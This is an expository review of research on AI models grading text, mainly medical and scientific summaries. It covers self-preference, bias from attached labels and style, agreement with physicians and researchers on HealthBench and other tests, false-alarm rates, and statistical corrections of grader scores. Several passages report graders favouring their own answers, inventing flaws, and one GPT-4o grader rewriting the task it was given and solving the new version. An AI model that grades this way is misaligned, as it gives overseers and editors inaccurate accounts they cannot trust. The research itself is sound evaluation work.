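For Llama 3.1 8B, instability was 0.08 before training and 0.05 after the best training method. By majority vote, the trained version judged about 81% of pairs correctly. These figures imply that it gave no correct verdict in any of the three runs for at least 14% of pairs. At least about three quarters of its errors were therefore consistent, so repeating the call would do little to remove them.

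Unreadable replies were less common, averaging 1.6% with the best training method and 3.6% with another. The program should retry these calls and separately count any that still fail, because treating them as failing grades would make good summaries look bad.

### Self-preference

Many developers use the same model, or a closely related one, to both generate text and grade it. If the grader scores its own text higher than other text, it may be biased, or its text may be better. Researchers have tried two ways to distinguish these explanations.

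*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

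self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a designated answer when neither is its own

For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased model, the difference was 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it usually chose the other model's answer. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero.

Models that wrote better answers were not reliably less biased towards their own, and neither were models that were better at telling good answers from bad ones. LongCat was the best of the 20 models at picking the better of two clearly unequal answers, yet it favoured its own answers the most. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was also good at this task and had almost no bias.

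The measure has two weaknesses. "Equal" means equal according to GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. The subtraction also can't fully remove general preferences for a style, because either of the two other answers can be the designated one, so the second rate mainly reflects how consistently a model chooses. A model that writes and prefers long answers would still seem to favour itself.

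*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. An answer that its own model ranked second and the other seven ranked fourth on average would show a self-preference of two places.

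| Model | Places gained from its own ranking | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Score it gave itself, compared with others' average (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
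| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

All eight graders favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The other columns are less useful for detecting bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked most rivals above itself, but the other graders ranked its answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did but still ranked them near the top, so it is probably just a strict marker.

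The number of places a model gains by grading its own answers can also be misleading. The other graders already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. Its smaller gain therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does not prevent self-preference, since graders in the main test favored their own answers without seeing the names. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places, and removing the rubric made almost no difference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to familiar style or reasoning. The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study can't show whether a model or its seven rivals ranked that model's answers more accurately.

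This study found self-preference in every model, while Yang and colleagues found it in fewer than half. The reason is unclear, since the studies used different models, questions and methods. A developer should therefore measure the bias in their chosen grader, which requires only a few graders from other companies and a set of texts for all of them to grade.

Changing the prompt may also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three must have been much smaller. Asking for an explanation before the verdict did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

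### Shared blind spots

A grader that doesn't favor its own text can still miss errors that it would make itself. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 67%. The odds of recovery double, from 1 to 2, but patients are only about a third more likely to recover. A generator might report this odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely to recover". If the grader also confuses odds with probability, it will mark the sentence as correct.

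Mistakes that the grader shares with the generator are worse than random ones because repeating the grading doesn't remove them. Suppose 100 of a generator's 1,000 claims are wrong, and the grader misses each error 20% of the time at random. Twenty wrong claims get through, and a majority vote of three calls cuts that to about 10. Now suppose the grader shares the misunderstanding behind half the errors. It passes all 50 of those errors and 10 of the other 50, so 60 get through, and a majority vote of three calls only cuts that to about 55.

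Related models may be especially likely to share mistakes because, Li and colleagues argue, they tend to have similar training data and gaps in knowledge. A GPT grader may therefore give high marks to errors that GPT models routinely overlook. Li and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. Favouritism within model families is a separate problem, for which there is some evidence. Among graders that judge text about images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

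Using a grader from another company is a sensible but incomplete precaution, because most large models learn from much of the same text. Expert labels are still needed to find the mistakes that all the models make.

### Labels and polished writing

Graders may also change a score because of a note attached to the text. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes or citations to answers, or slightly changed their style, while keeping the facts the same. Seven models then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score for Llama 3.1 8B on 500 biomedical questions. Changes smaller than about 0.15 could be due to chance.

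| Feature | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision note | "Carefully revised" | +1.08 | "Raw AI output" | −0.79 |
| Citations | An invented reference | +0.21 | "Citation needed" | −1.25 |
| Earlier reviews | Most reviewers liked it | −0.21 | Most disliked it | −1.03 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.10 | Shorter | −0.51 |
| Stated author | GPT-4 | +0.10 | GPT-2 | −0.31 |
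| Tone | Scholarly | +0.21 | Emotional | −0.05 |

Unfavourable features changed scores more than favourable ones did for all seven graders. Across all subjects, unfavourable features lowered scores by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while favourable ones raised scores by no more than 0.24. These are older models, and most of the newer or larger ones in the group were less affected.

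A warning that nobody has reviewed a text could be a good reason to trust it less, so Xu and colleagues tested whether people changed their ratings too. Graduate students in computer science compared original and altered answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. They rated 250 pairs for each of six features (all those in the table except the stated author, plus the author's social identity). Their average ratings for overall quality stayed close to 3, between 2.94 and 2.99.

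But the students compared the two versions, so they could see that the answers were almost identical, while the models scored each version separately. People who read only the version marked "raw AI output" might also have lowered their scores. The test supports calling the models' reaction a bias, but it doesn't show that people would avoid it under the same conditions.

A program can delete author names, review notes and claims of careful revision before grading, but it can't remove the influence of writing style. According to Li and colleagues, graders in healthcare studies have rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, and have treated clear organisation as a sign of completeness and an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. In the study of doctors' questions, Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, even after they adjusted for which model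 wrote it. Some of that gain may reflect more complete answers rather than bias. For a patient summary with a word limit, however, the rubric should state that extra length earns no credit.

### Machine summaries compared with human ones

Style may also put human writers at a disadvantage. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small models to choose between human and machine summaries, all about 100 words long, of 562 news and how-to articles. They showed each model every pair in both orders and counted only consistent choices.

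The models rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all of them preferred machine text more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words, a pattern called overlap bias. When the summaries were very similar, the models more often just chose whichever came first or last. Even summaries from a model with only one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) benefited from this preference, so the graders were not simply recognising a stronger writer.

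No people judged which summaries were better, and some of the machine summaries may have been better. The graders were also small, with at most about 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a publisher shouldn't use such a comparison as proof that a generator writes better than the publisher's staff. Scoring each summary separately against the source avoids comparing styles directly, though a grader could still give machine-like prose a higher score.

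### Lenient grades and invented flaws

Some graders mark too leniently. Li and colleagues describe one in medical education that did so until it was told to be stricter. As with Overton's "harsh, but fair" prompt, stricter marks aren't necessarily more accurate.

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) tests AI graders of scientific question answering for optimism bias, a tendency to be positive when the task calls for criticism. Four open models answered research questions using the abstracts of relevant papers. The questions came from two collections, one with 348 questions across 33 fields and one with 73 biomedical questions. The graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including correctness, completeness, conciseness and readability.

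D'Souza and colleagues then made subtle and extreme changes to the answers, each meant to lower a particular score. To lower the conciseness score, they added repetition. One altered answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific Ocean included the score of an Olympic basketball final. A grader that gives every answer a 5 would look good on the originals but fail on these. They found that models were unexpectedly fragile as graders of the altered answers.

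Their remedy was to train Llama 3.1 8B in two stages, first on examples of grading and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good verdicts. The faults in the altered answers were already known, so the method needed no human ratings. The biomedical study by de Oliveira and colleagues, which used the same model, supports this order of training. The two stages together raised accuracy on trial details and clinical calculations from 0.75 to 0.84, while reinforcement learning alone left overall accuracy 0.06 lower than with no training. In both studies, though, a program introduced the faults, so a grader trained on them may be worse at finding the mistakes that generators make naturally.

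Li and colleagues report that some graders also misdescribe the text they are grading or invent flaws in it. One system based on GPT-4o changed the matching task it was supposed to grade and then solved the new version. An invented flaw lowers the score of a good summary and could lead an editor to change a sentence that was already true.

A partial remedy is to require an exact quotation for every fault and have a program check that the quoted words appear in the summary. If a grader faults sentence B of the walking study because it "claims that walking prevents dementia", the program won't find those words and can reject the fault. The program can't detect when a grader quotes the sentence correctly but misinterprets it.

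## How closely graders agree with experts

A grader free of all these biases could still reach different verdicts from a qualified person. To check for this, a developer has the grader and at least two experts judge the same items, then compares how often the grader agrees with an expert and how often the experts agree with each other.

Agreement between the experts matters because they make mistakes too. Suppose two experts check sentences for overclaims, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of the sentences, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A grader that was always right would agree with each expert 90% of the time, and a grader as good as the experts would agree 82% of the time, so a developer who required 95% agreement would reject both graders.

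Experts' agreement with one another is therefore a benchmark that a grader can exceed. But a grader that exceeds it isn't necessarily a better judge than the experts. It may be good at predicting what a typical expert would say, including any mistakes that experts share, while lacking the quirks that make individual experts disagree.

### Tests on HealthBench

Much of the medical evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. For part of it, two to five physicians also judged whether an AI model's answer met each criterion. Researchers usually compare graders with the physicians' judgments using macro F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose it would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met", 0 for "not met", and a macro F1 of about 0.44.

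Two tests used the physicians' labels directly. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model from Google, on all the labelled answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a random sample.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers and drug names. Two Japanese physicians judged an AI answer to each one. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. A review group that included physicians settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared nine grader set-ups with the final labels. They also tested graders on 52 of the original English conversations.

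| Test | Compared with | Graders' macro F1 | Physicians' macro F1 with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Individual physicians, 29,511 items | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Individual physicians, 3,000 items | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Hisada and colleagues, English | Individual physicians, 412 items | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
| Hisada and colleagues, Japanese | Final labels, 997 items | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |

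The graders did slightly better than the physicians in the two large English tests, worse in the small one and apparently much better in the Japanese one. Differences in method probably explain most of this.

**Physicians score higher against final labels that they helped to set.** When two physicians disagree and a reviewer sides with one, only the other counts as wrong. The Japanese physicians disagreed on 24.4% of items, so each would be wrong on about 12.2% on average, even if the reviewers had chosen between them at random. Their actual scores against the final labels were 0.858 and 0.898. The best grader scored 0.851 on the same labels, slightly below both physicians. That comparison is unfair to the grader, and a fairer one would use a third physician who did not help to set the labels.

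**At the same rate of agreement, macro F1 is lower when one label is rare.** In the final Japanese labels, 48% were "met", compared with 77% in the English data. If two physicians agree on 75.6% of items, their macro F1 is about 0.76 when half the labels are "met" but about 0.66 when 77% are. The Japanese physicians' higher score therefore doesn't mean they agreed more often than the English-language physicians.

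**The small English test is imprecise.** The 95% interval for Gemma's score on 3,671 conversations was 0.692 to 0.705. With the English test's 52 conversations, it would be about eight times wider, or roughly 0.05 either way. The gap between graders and physicians in that test was 0.05 to 0.06, so chance could explain much of it. The two large tests are better evidence, and suggest that a good grader agrees with a physician about as often as another physician does.

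That result covers only 34 general criteria, on topics such as emergency referrals and hedging. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single question. For example, one criterion is whether the answer states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Agnoli and colleagues later used GPT-4.1 to check Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria, many of which apply to only one question.

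Agreement can vary greatly with the type of criterion. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma to grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Part of HealthBench | GPT-4.1 as grader | Gemma-4-31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| Hard conversations | 22.8% | 34.4% |
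| General criteria only | 90.6% | 84.2% |

Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones. The two graders agree with physicians about equally well on the general criteria, but their overall scores for the same model differ by 7 points. They graded answers from separate runs, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues think the graders caused the difference, because Gemma's score was higher than even the score OpenAI reported for the model with longer reasoning.

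### Where physicians disagree

At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of the labelled HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. They split the variation in the labels into three parts:

- **Which physician gave the label:** 2.4%
- **Which criterion it concerned:** 15.8%
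- **Everything else:** 81.8%

Differences in how strict physicians are therefore account for very little of the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Part of the remaining 81.8% of the variation arises because some answers clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't. But the published disagreement rate implies that roughly 60% of the total variation comes from physicians giving different labels to the same answer.

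Missing information was one of the few causes identified. A separate group of physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how to judge an answer when the medical evidence is unclear, but they disagree more when they have to guess the patient's circumstances. Hedging also produced the least disagreement of the seven topics in the data, at 19.2%, compared with 30.0% for whether an answer should have asked for more context. For a scientific summary, telling both the experts and the grader who the readers are and how the study worked would provide the equivalent context.

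But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the content of the answer also explained little. Some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently on another day. The study can't measure this because no physician judged a case twice.

### Confidence and fit with the setting

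Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested Gemma on criteria closer to accuracy, audience fit and hedging. Clinicians had compared pairs of AI answers about invented patient cases without knowing which model wrote each answer. They chose the better answer overall and on five criteria, including appropriate confidence. The grader's instructions defined this as certainty that fits the evidence, with hedges where the evidence is weak. The table gives kappas.

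| Criterion | Grader with individual clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.478 | 0.509 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| Fit with the clinical setting and question | 0.486 | 0.615 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.418 | 0.446 |
| Safety | 0.204 | 0.306 |

The grader agreed with a clinician on confidence about as well as another clinician did. This is encouraging for hedging scores, although a kappa of 0.4 means that even clinicians often disagree about how confident an answer should be. The grader was clearly worse than a clinician at judging fit with the setting, which is the closest of the five criteria to audience fit, possibly because it has less information than a practising clinician about what a particular clinic can do.

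These figures come from 576 pairs on which every clinician had chosen the same overall verdict, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower. When the researchers also left out pairs on which clinicians disagreed about confidence, the grader's kappa for confidence rose to 0.604. A developer who tests a grader only on items where the experts agree will overestimate how closely it matches expert judgment.

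A larger or more expensive model doesn't always agree more closely with experts. Gemma matched the clinicians' overall verdict on 76.4% of the pairs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched it on 65.5%. In the Japanese test, the best of the nine set-ups was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched off, and the worst was GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Choosing the better scientific answer

Graders do much worse when they have to predict which of two scientific answers a researcher will prefer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a website where researchers ask questions about the literature in their field. Two models answer each question from the same set of up to 30 paper extracts, and the researcher votes for the better answer. The main group of voters was 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications.

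Zhao and colleagues then gave graders 2,000 of these pairs, leaving out ties, and asked them to pick the winner. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the researcher's vote |
|---|---|
| Same researcher, at least two weeks later | 94% |
| Another researcher in a similar field | 82% |
| o3 (the best grader) | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 60.6% |
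| Llama 4 Maverick (the worst grader) | 57.5% |

The human figures come from a separate sample of 400 pairs, so the comparison is approximate. All the graders date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the 17-point gap between o3 and a second researcher is too large for researchers' inconsistency to explain.

Such votes can test whether a grader favours the same systems as researchers do, but they can't validate an accuracy score, and neither can the chatbot votes that Zheng and colleagues collected. The researchers tended to prefer answers whose citations supported their claims, but they also slightly preferred longer answers. If a grader picks a different answer from the researcher, it may have failed to detect a factual error, or it may have weighed the same qualities differently.

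### Judging research proposals

Judging whether research is worth doing may be even harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals for experiments. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and stated how confident they were. The final test contains only the 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences.

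Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the final choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and may have been little better than chance.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance to judge the proposals. By the reader's estimate, the people spent about ten minutes on each one, while the model wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might change both figures. The researchers' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which produce useful results.

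### Finding what an answer leaves out

A single criterion can also be very hard to grade, as DeLucia and colleagues found in their study of incomplete medical answers. They used AUC to measure how well graders separated complete answers from incomplete ones. AUC is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

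On 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, the graders' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. They were somewhat higher on HealthBench, at 0.50 to 0.66, but GPT-4.1 had produced the reference verdicts there by applying the clinicians' criteria, so the first set is better evidence about agreement with clinicians. The graders would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90% of the incomplete answers in either set would still have required reading at least 90% of all the answers.

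Showing the grader marked examples changed how often it flagged answers more than how well it distinguished answers that should be flagged from those that shouldn't. On HealthBench, examples raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 from 0.76 to 0.83 but lowered its AUC from 0.66 to 0.62, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have thought the grader had improved.

When a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons overlapped only partly in 45.2% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged the lack of a list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. An automated rewrite based on the grader's comments would still have lacked the clinician's warning.

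Both omissions could be real, as Ghafoor and colleagues found when they checked different reasons for rejecting misleading health claims. GPT-5 Mini also judged whether the reasons matched, even though it was one of the graders under test. But when a grader passed an answer that the clinician considered incomplete, it usually showed no sign of having detected the clinician's concern, which points to a real weakness. The three models in the study are now old, so newer ones may detect more.

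### Narrow criteria and overall quality

These studies suggest that graders agree with experts best when the criterion states exactly what to look for. In the large HealthBench tests, the grader only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, and it matched physicians about as well as physicians matched each other. In the two studies where graders had to choose the better scientific answer or research proposal, the best grader in each was about 17 percentage points behind a human expert.

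The studies are hard to compare directly because they also used different models, subjects and measures. Bavaresco (2025) compared graders with people on many language tasks and found that reliability varied with the quality being judged, the expertise of the human judges and whether a person or a model had written the text. A grader that agrees with experts on medical criteria may therefore not agree with them on, say, physics summaries.

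A grader asked "Is anything important missing?" is judging only completeness, but it must work out what the answer should have contained. A specific question, such as "Does the summary state that the study can't establish a cause?", is much easier to check. A developer can use an expert's list of essential facts, like the one used to measure factual recall, to replace the broad question with several specific ones.

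### Average scores and single verdicts

A grader that often chooses the wrong answer on individual questions can still identify the better of two generators. Suppose researchers prefer generator X to generator Y on 70% of questions, and a grader matches their choice 65% of the time, with random errors. The grader will prefer X on 56% of questions (0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35). Over 1,000 questions, that is enough to show that X is better, although X's lead appears as 56% to 44% instead of 70% to 30%.

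This works only if the errors are random. If the grader prefers long answers and Y writes longer ones, more questions will make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Average scores can also be too high or too low even when the ranking is right. All nine set-ups in the Japanese test gave lower average scores than the final labels, by 0.05 to 0.22 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the SmoothScore study, GPT-5 ranked the systems more reliably than it estimated the gaps between them.

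Hisada and colleagues also found that a stable ranking can hide a faulty rubric. They graded 18 models with their adapted rubric and with a plain machine translation of the original. The rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.817), and the average score differed by only 0.027. But when they graded identical answers, 17.7% of verdicts changed on reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they regraded unchanged criteria.

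In one case about chest pain, the translated rubric required answers to give a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 did. Under the adapted rubric, 48 met the requirement because they gave the Japanese number, 119. A grader that followed the translated rubric perfectly would have marked those 48 down for correct advice.

Some of the original rubrics also contained contradictory criteria. One, about medication for postpartum depression, deducted 10 points for advising the patient to split or skip doses without first consulting a psychiatrist, but awarded 7 for suggesting split or skipped doses. A grader could agree with physicians on both criteria and still produce a meaningless total. Before measuring agreement, a developer should have an expert read the whole rubric and check that a good answer can get full marks.

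## Cost, false alarms and correction against expert samples

A grader that only roughly matches an expert can still be worth using, because it can read every text and experts can't. But when faults are rare, even a fairly good grader will mostly flag texts that are fine. A small set of expert labels can correct the overall figures, but not the individual verdicts.

### Time and cost on the same summaries

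In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models score AI-written summaries of patients' records. Seven physicians had already scored these summaries with the same nine-part rubric. A physician took about 600 seconds per summary, while OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

The grader's scores were close to the physicians' scores. On 40 summaries kept for testing, the median score from the seven physicians and the median from seven runs of the grader had an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 means the scores are identical. A single run may agree less well with the physicians. Seven runs would cost about 35 cents.

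The saving grows each time the generator changes. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt and wants to check 200 summaries from each. At those speeds and prices, the 4,000 evaluations would take physicians about 667 hours, while running the grader once on each summary would cost about $200 in total. In practice, physicians would check only a few summaries from a few versions, and they could miss a fault that appeared only in version 17.

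Hiring non-experts can save money, but their annotations may be unreliable. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 online crowdworkers to mark unsupported statements in 496 short promotional texts about hotels, at a cost of almost £800 including pilot studies. Each worker also received two texts with an obvious error, such as a Dubai hotel with views of the Hudson River, and was offered a bonus for catching both. Only 24% passed this check. In-house experts later reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors.

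Running the models on the same task cost less than $100, but their results weren't good either. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Asking the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct text, made them mark even more errors. These models are now old, but crowdworkers would presumably struggle more with a clinical trial, since checking a hotel's location takes no training.

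### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of a generator's summaries contain an overclaim. A grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 summaries, the results would be:

| | Overclaim | No overclaim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Grader passes | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct. The grader isn't especially bad, but good summaries so outnumber those with overclaims that most of its flags are mistakes. If 30% of the summaries contained an overclaim, about 77% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

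In this example, a pass is much more informative than a flag. Only 4 of the 886 summaries that passed (about 0.5%) contain an overclaim, compared with 2% of summaries before grading, so an editor could reasonably spend little time on the summaries that pass. Flagged summaries would take much more time. At 100,000 summaries a month, the grader would flag 11,400. If an expert took ten minutes over each, the checks would take 1,900 hours, mostly on summaries with nothing wrong.

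For rare faults, reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching a few extra overclaims. Catching every overclaim while still wrongly flagging 10% of the rest would raise the grader's precision only from 14% to 17%. Still catching 80% but wrongly flagging only 1% would raise it to 62%.

### How one company cut its false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of the graders used by MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each looks for one fault, such as a false claim, excessive praise or language too hard for the pupils. A second model rechecked the 140,000 failures that the company's graders had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them.

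The team made three changes:

- A grader now has to fail a text in every one of several runs, up to five. The program stops at the first pass, so most good texts need only one call.
- Each grader uses whichever of three models worked best for its fault.
- The rubrics are more lenient. Depending on the grader, they may require a fault to be unambiguous or to affect most of the response, or tell the grader to judge the response as a whole and not fail it over one item on a checklist.

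The results below are for 2,482 invented test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The more lenient system found more real faults, which is odd. The new graders may have caught some that the old ones missed, or the first audit, which used fixed rules to dismiss many of the flags, may have thrown out some real faults. But even if all 43 real faults had been among the original flags, the starting precision would have been only about 1%.

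The improvement was also uneven. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off responses, which are easy to recognise. Only 13 of the 58 flags (about 22%) from the graders that look for other faults were correct. Rohlfs and colleagues also chose the final set-ups using the same test cases, so precision on new text may be lower.

Requiring several runs to agree can miss real faults. If the earlier grader's mistakes were independent across runs, requiring three runs to agree before flagging a summary would wrongly flag only 0.1% of good summaries and raise precision from 14% to about 91%. But it would catch only 51% of the overclaims (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), down from 80%. In practice, many mistakes recur from run to run, so both the benefit and the harm would be smaller.

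To guard against this, the team wrote 570 cases with severe, obvious faults, and the new graders caught all of them. This safeguard is useful but doesn't test for moderate faults. Most of the old graders had also caught all or nearly all of their severe cases, so the set was too easy to reveal much loss. A publisher of patient summaries would also need to include some slight overclaims and moderately difficult texts in the test set.

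MagicSchool changed its rubric so that a fault must affect most of the response, but it did not apply this rule to its factual-accuracy grader. A publisher of scientific text shouldn't apply it to accuracy or hedging, because one bad sentence can mislead a patient.

### Correcting the overall rate

A publisher may want to know how common overclaims are, even if it can't trust every flag. In the example above, the grader flagged 11.4% of summaries when the true rate was 2%. Grading more summaries would not fix this overestimate. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that more data narrows the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias.

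The publisher can correct the rate if it knows two things about the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real overclaims that the grader flags, which is the same as its recall. Specificity is the share of other texts that it passes. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

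true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 30% of texts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the estimated true rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 28.6%. For the earlier flagged rate of 11.4%, the estimate is 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test.

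*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure is too high when faults are rare and too low when they are common. For this grader, false alarms and missed overclaims cancel out when a third of texts contain an overclaim, so a raw figure of 30% needs only a small correction, while 11.4% needs a large one.

The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as a negative one. A grader with a specificity of 0.90 should flag about 10% of texts even if none contains an overclaim. If it happens to flag 8%, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and used the correction to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It replaced negative estimates with zero.

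### Correcting an average score

Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels more directly. The grader scores every text, and experts score a random sample of them. The developer then works out how far the experts' scores differ from the grader's on that sample and adds the difference to the grader's overall average:

corrected average = grader's average + average of (expert score − grader score)

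If the grader's average hedging score is 3.9 and experts score the sample 0.4 points lower on average than the grader does, the corrected average is 3.5. The same method works for the rate of overclaiming if each overclaim counts as 1 and any other text as 0.

The corrected average is only as precise as the estimate of the gap. Suppose the gap varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the grader has scored enough texts to make the uncertainty in its own average negligible. With 50 expert labels, the 95% interval around 3.5 is about 3.3 to 3.7. With 15, it is about 3.1 to 3.9, which includes the uncorrected score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that requires at least 15 labelled items, because earlier research had found that with very few labels the method could do worse than ordinary statistics. A publisher should treat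 15 as a bare minimum and aim for many more.

### Which method gives the narrower interval

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two corrections and proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates of a rate. They also studied a tuned version, which decides how much to rely on the grader:

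estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled texts − grader's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the grader's influence, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The developer chooses the λ that makes the estimate least variable.

The table applies their formulas to the example with a true rate of 28.6%. Experts have labelled a random sample of 200 summaries, and the grader has labelled the same 200 and another 1,000.

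| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The 200 expert labels alone | 22% to 35% |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 21% to 36% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 23% to 34% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference (λ = 0.57) | 24% to 33% |

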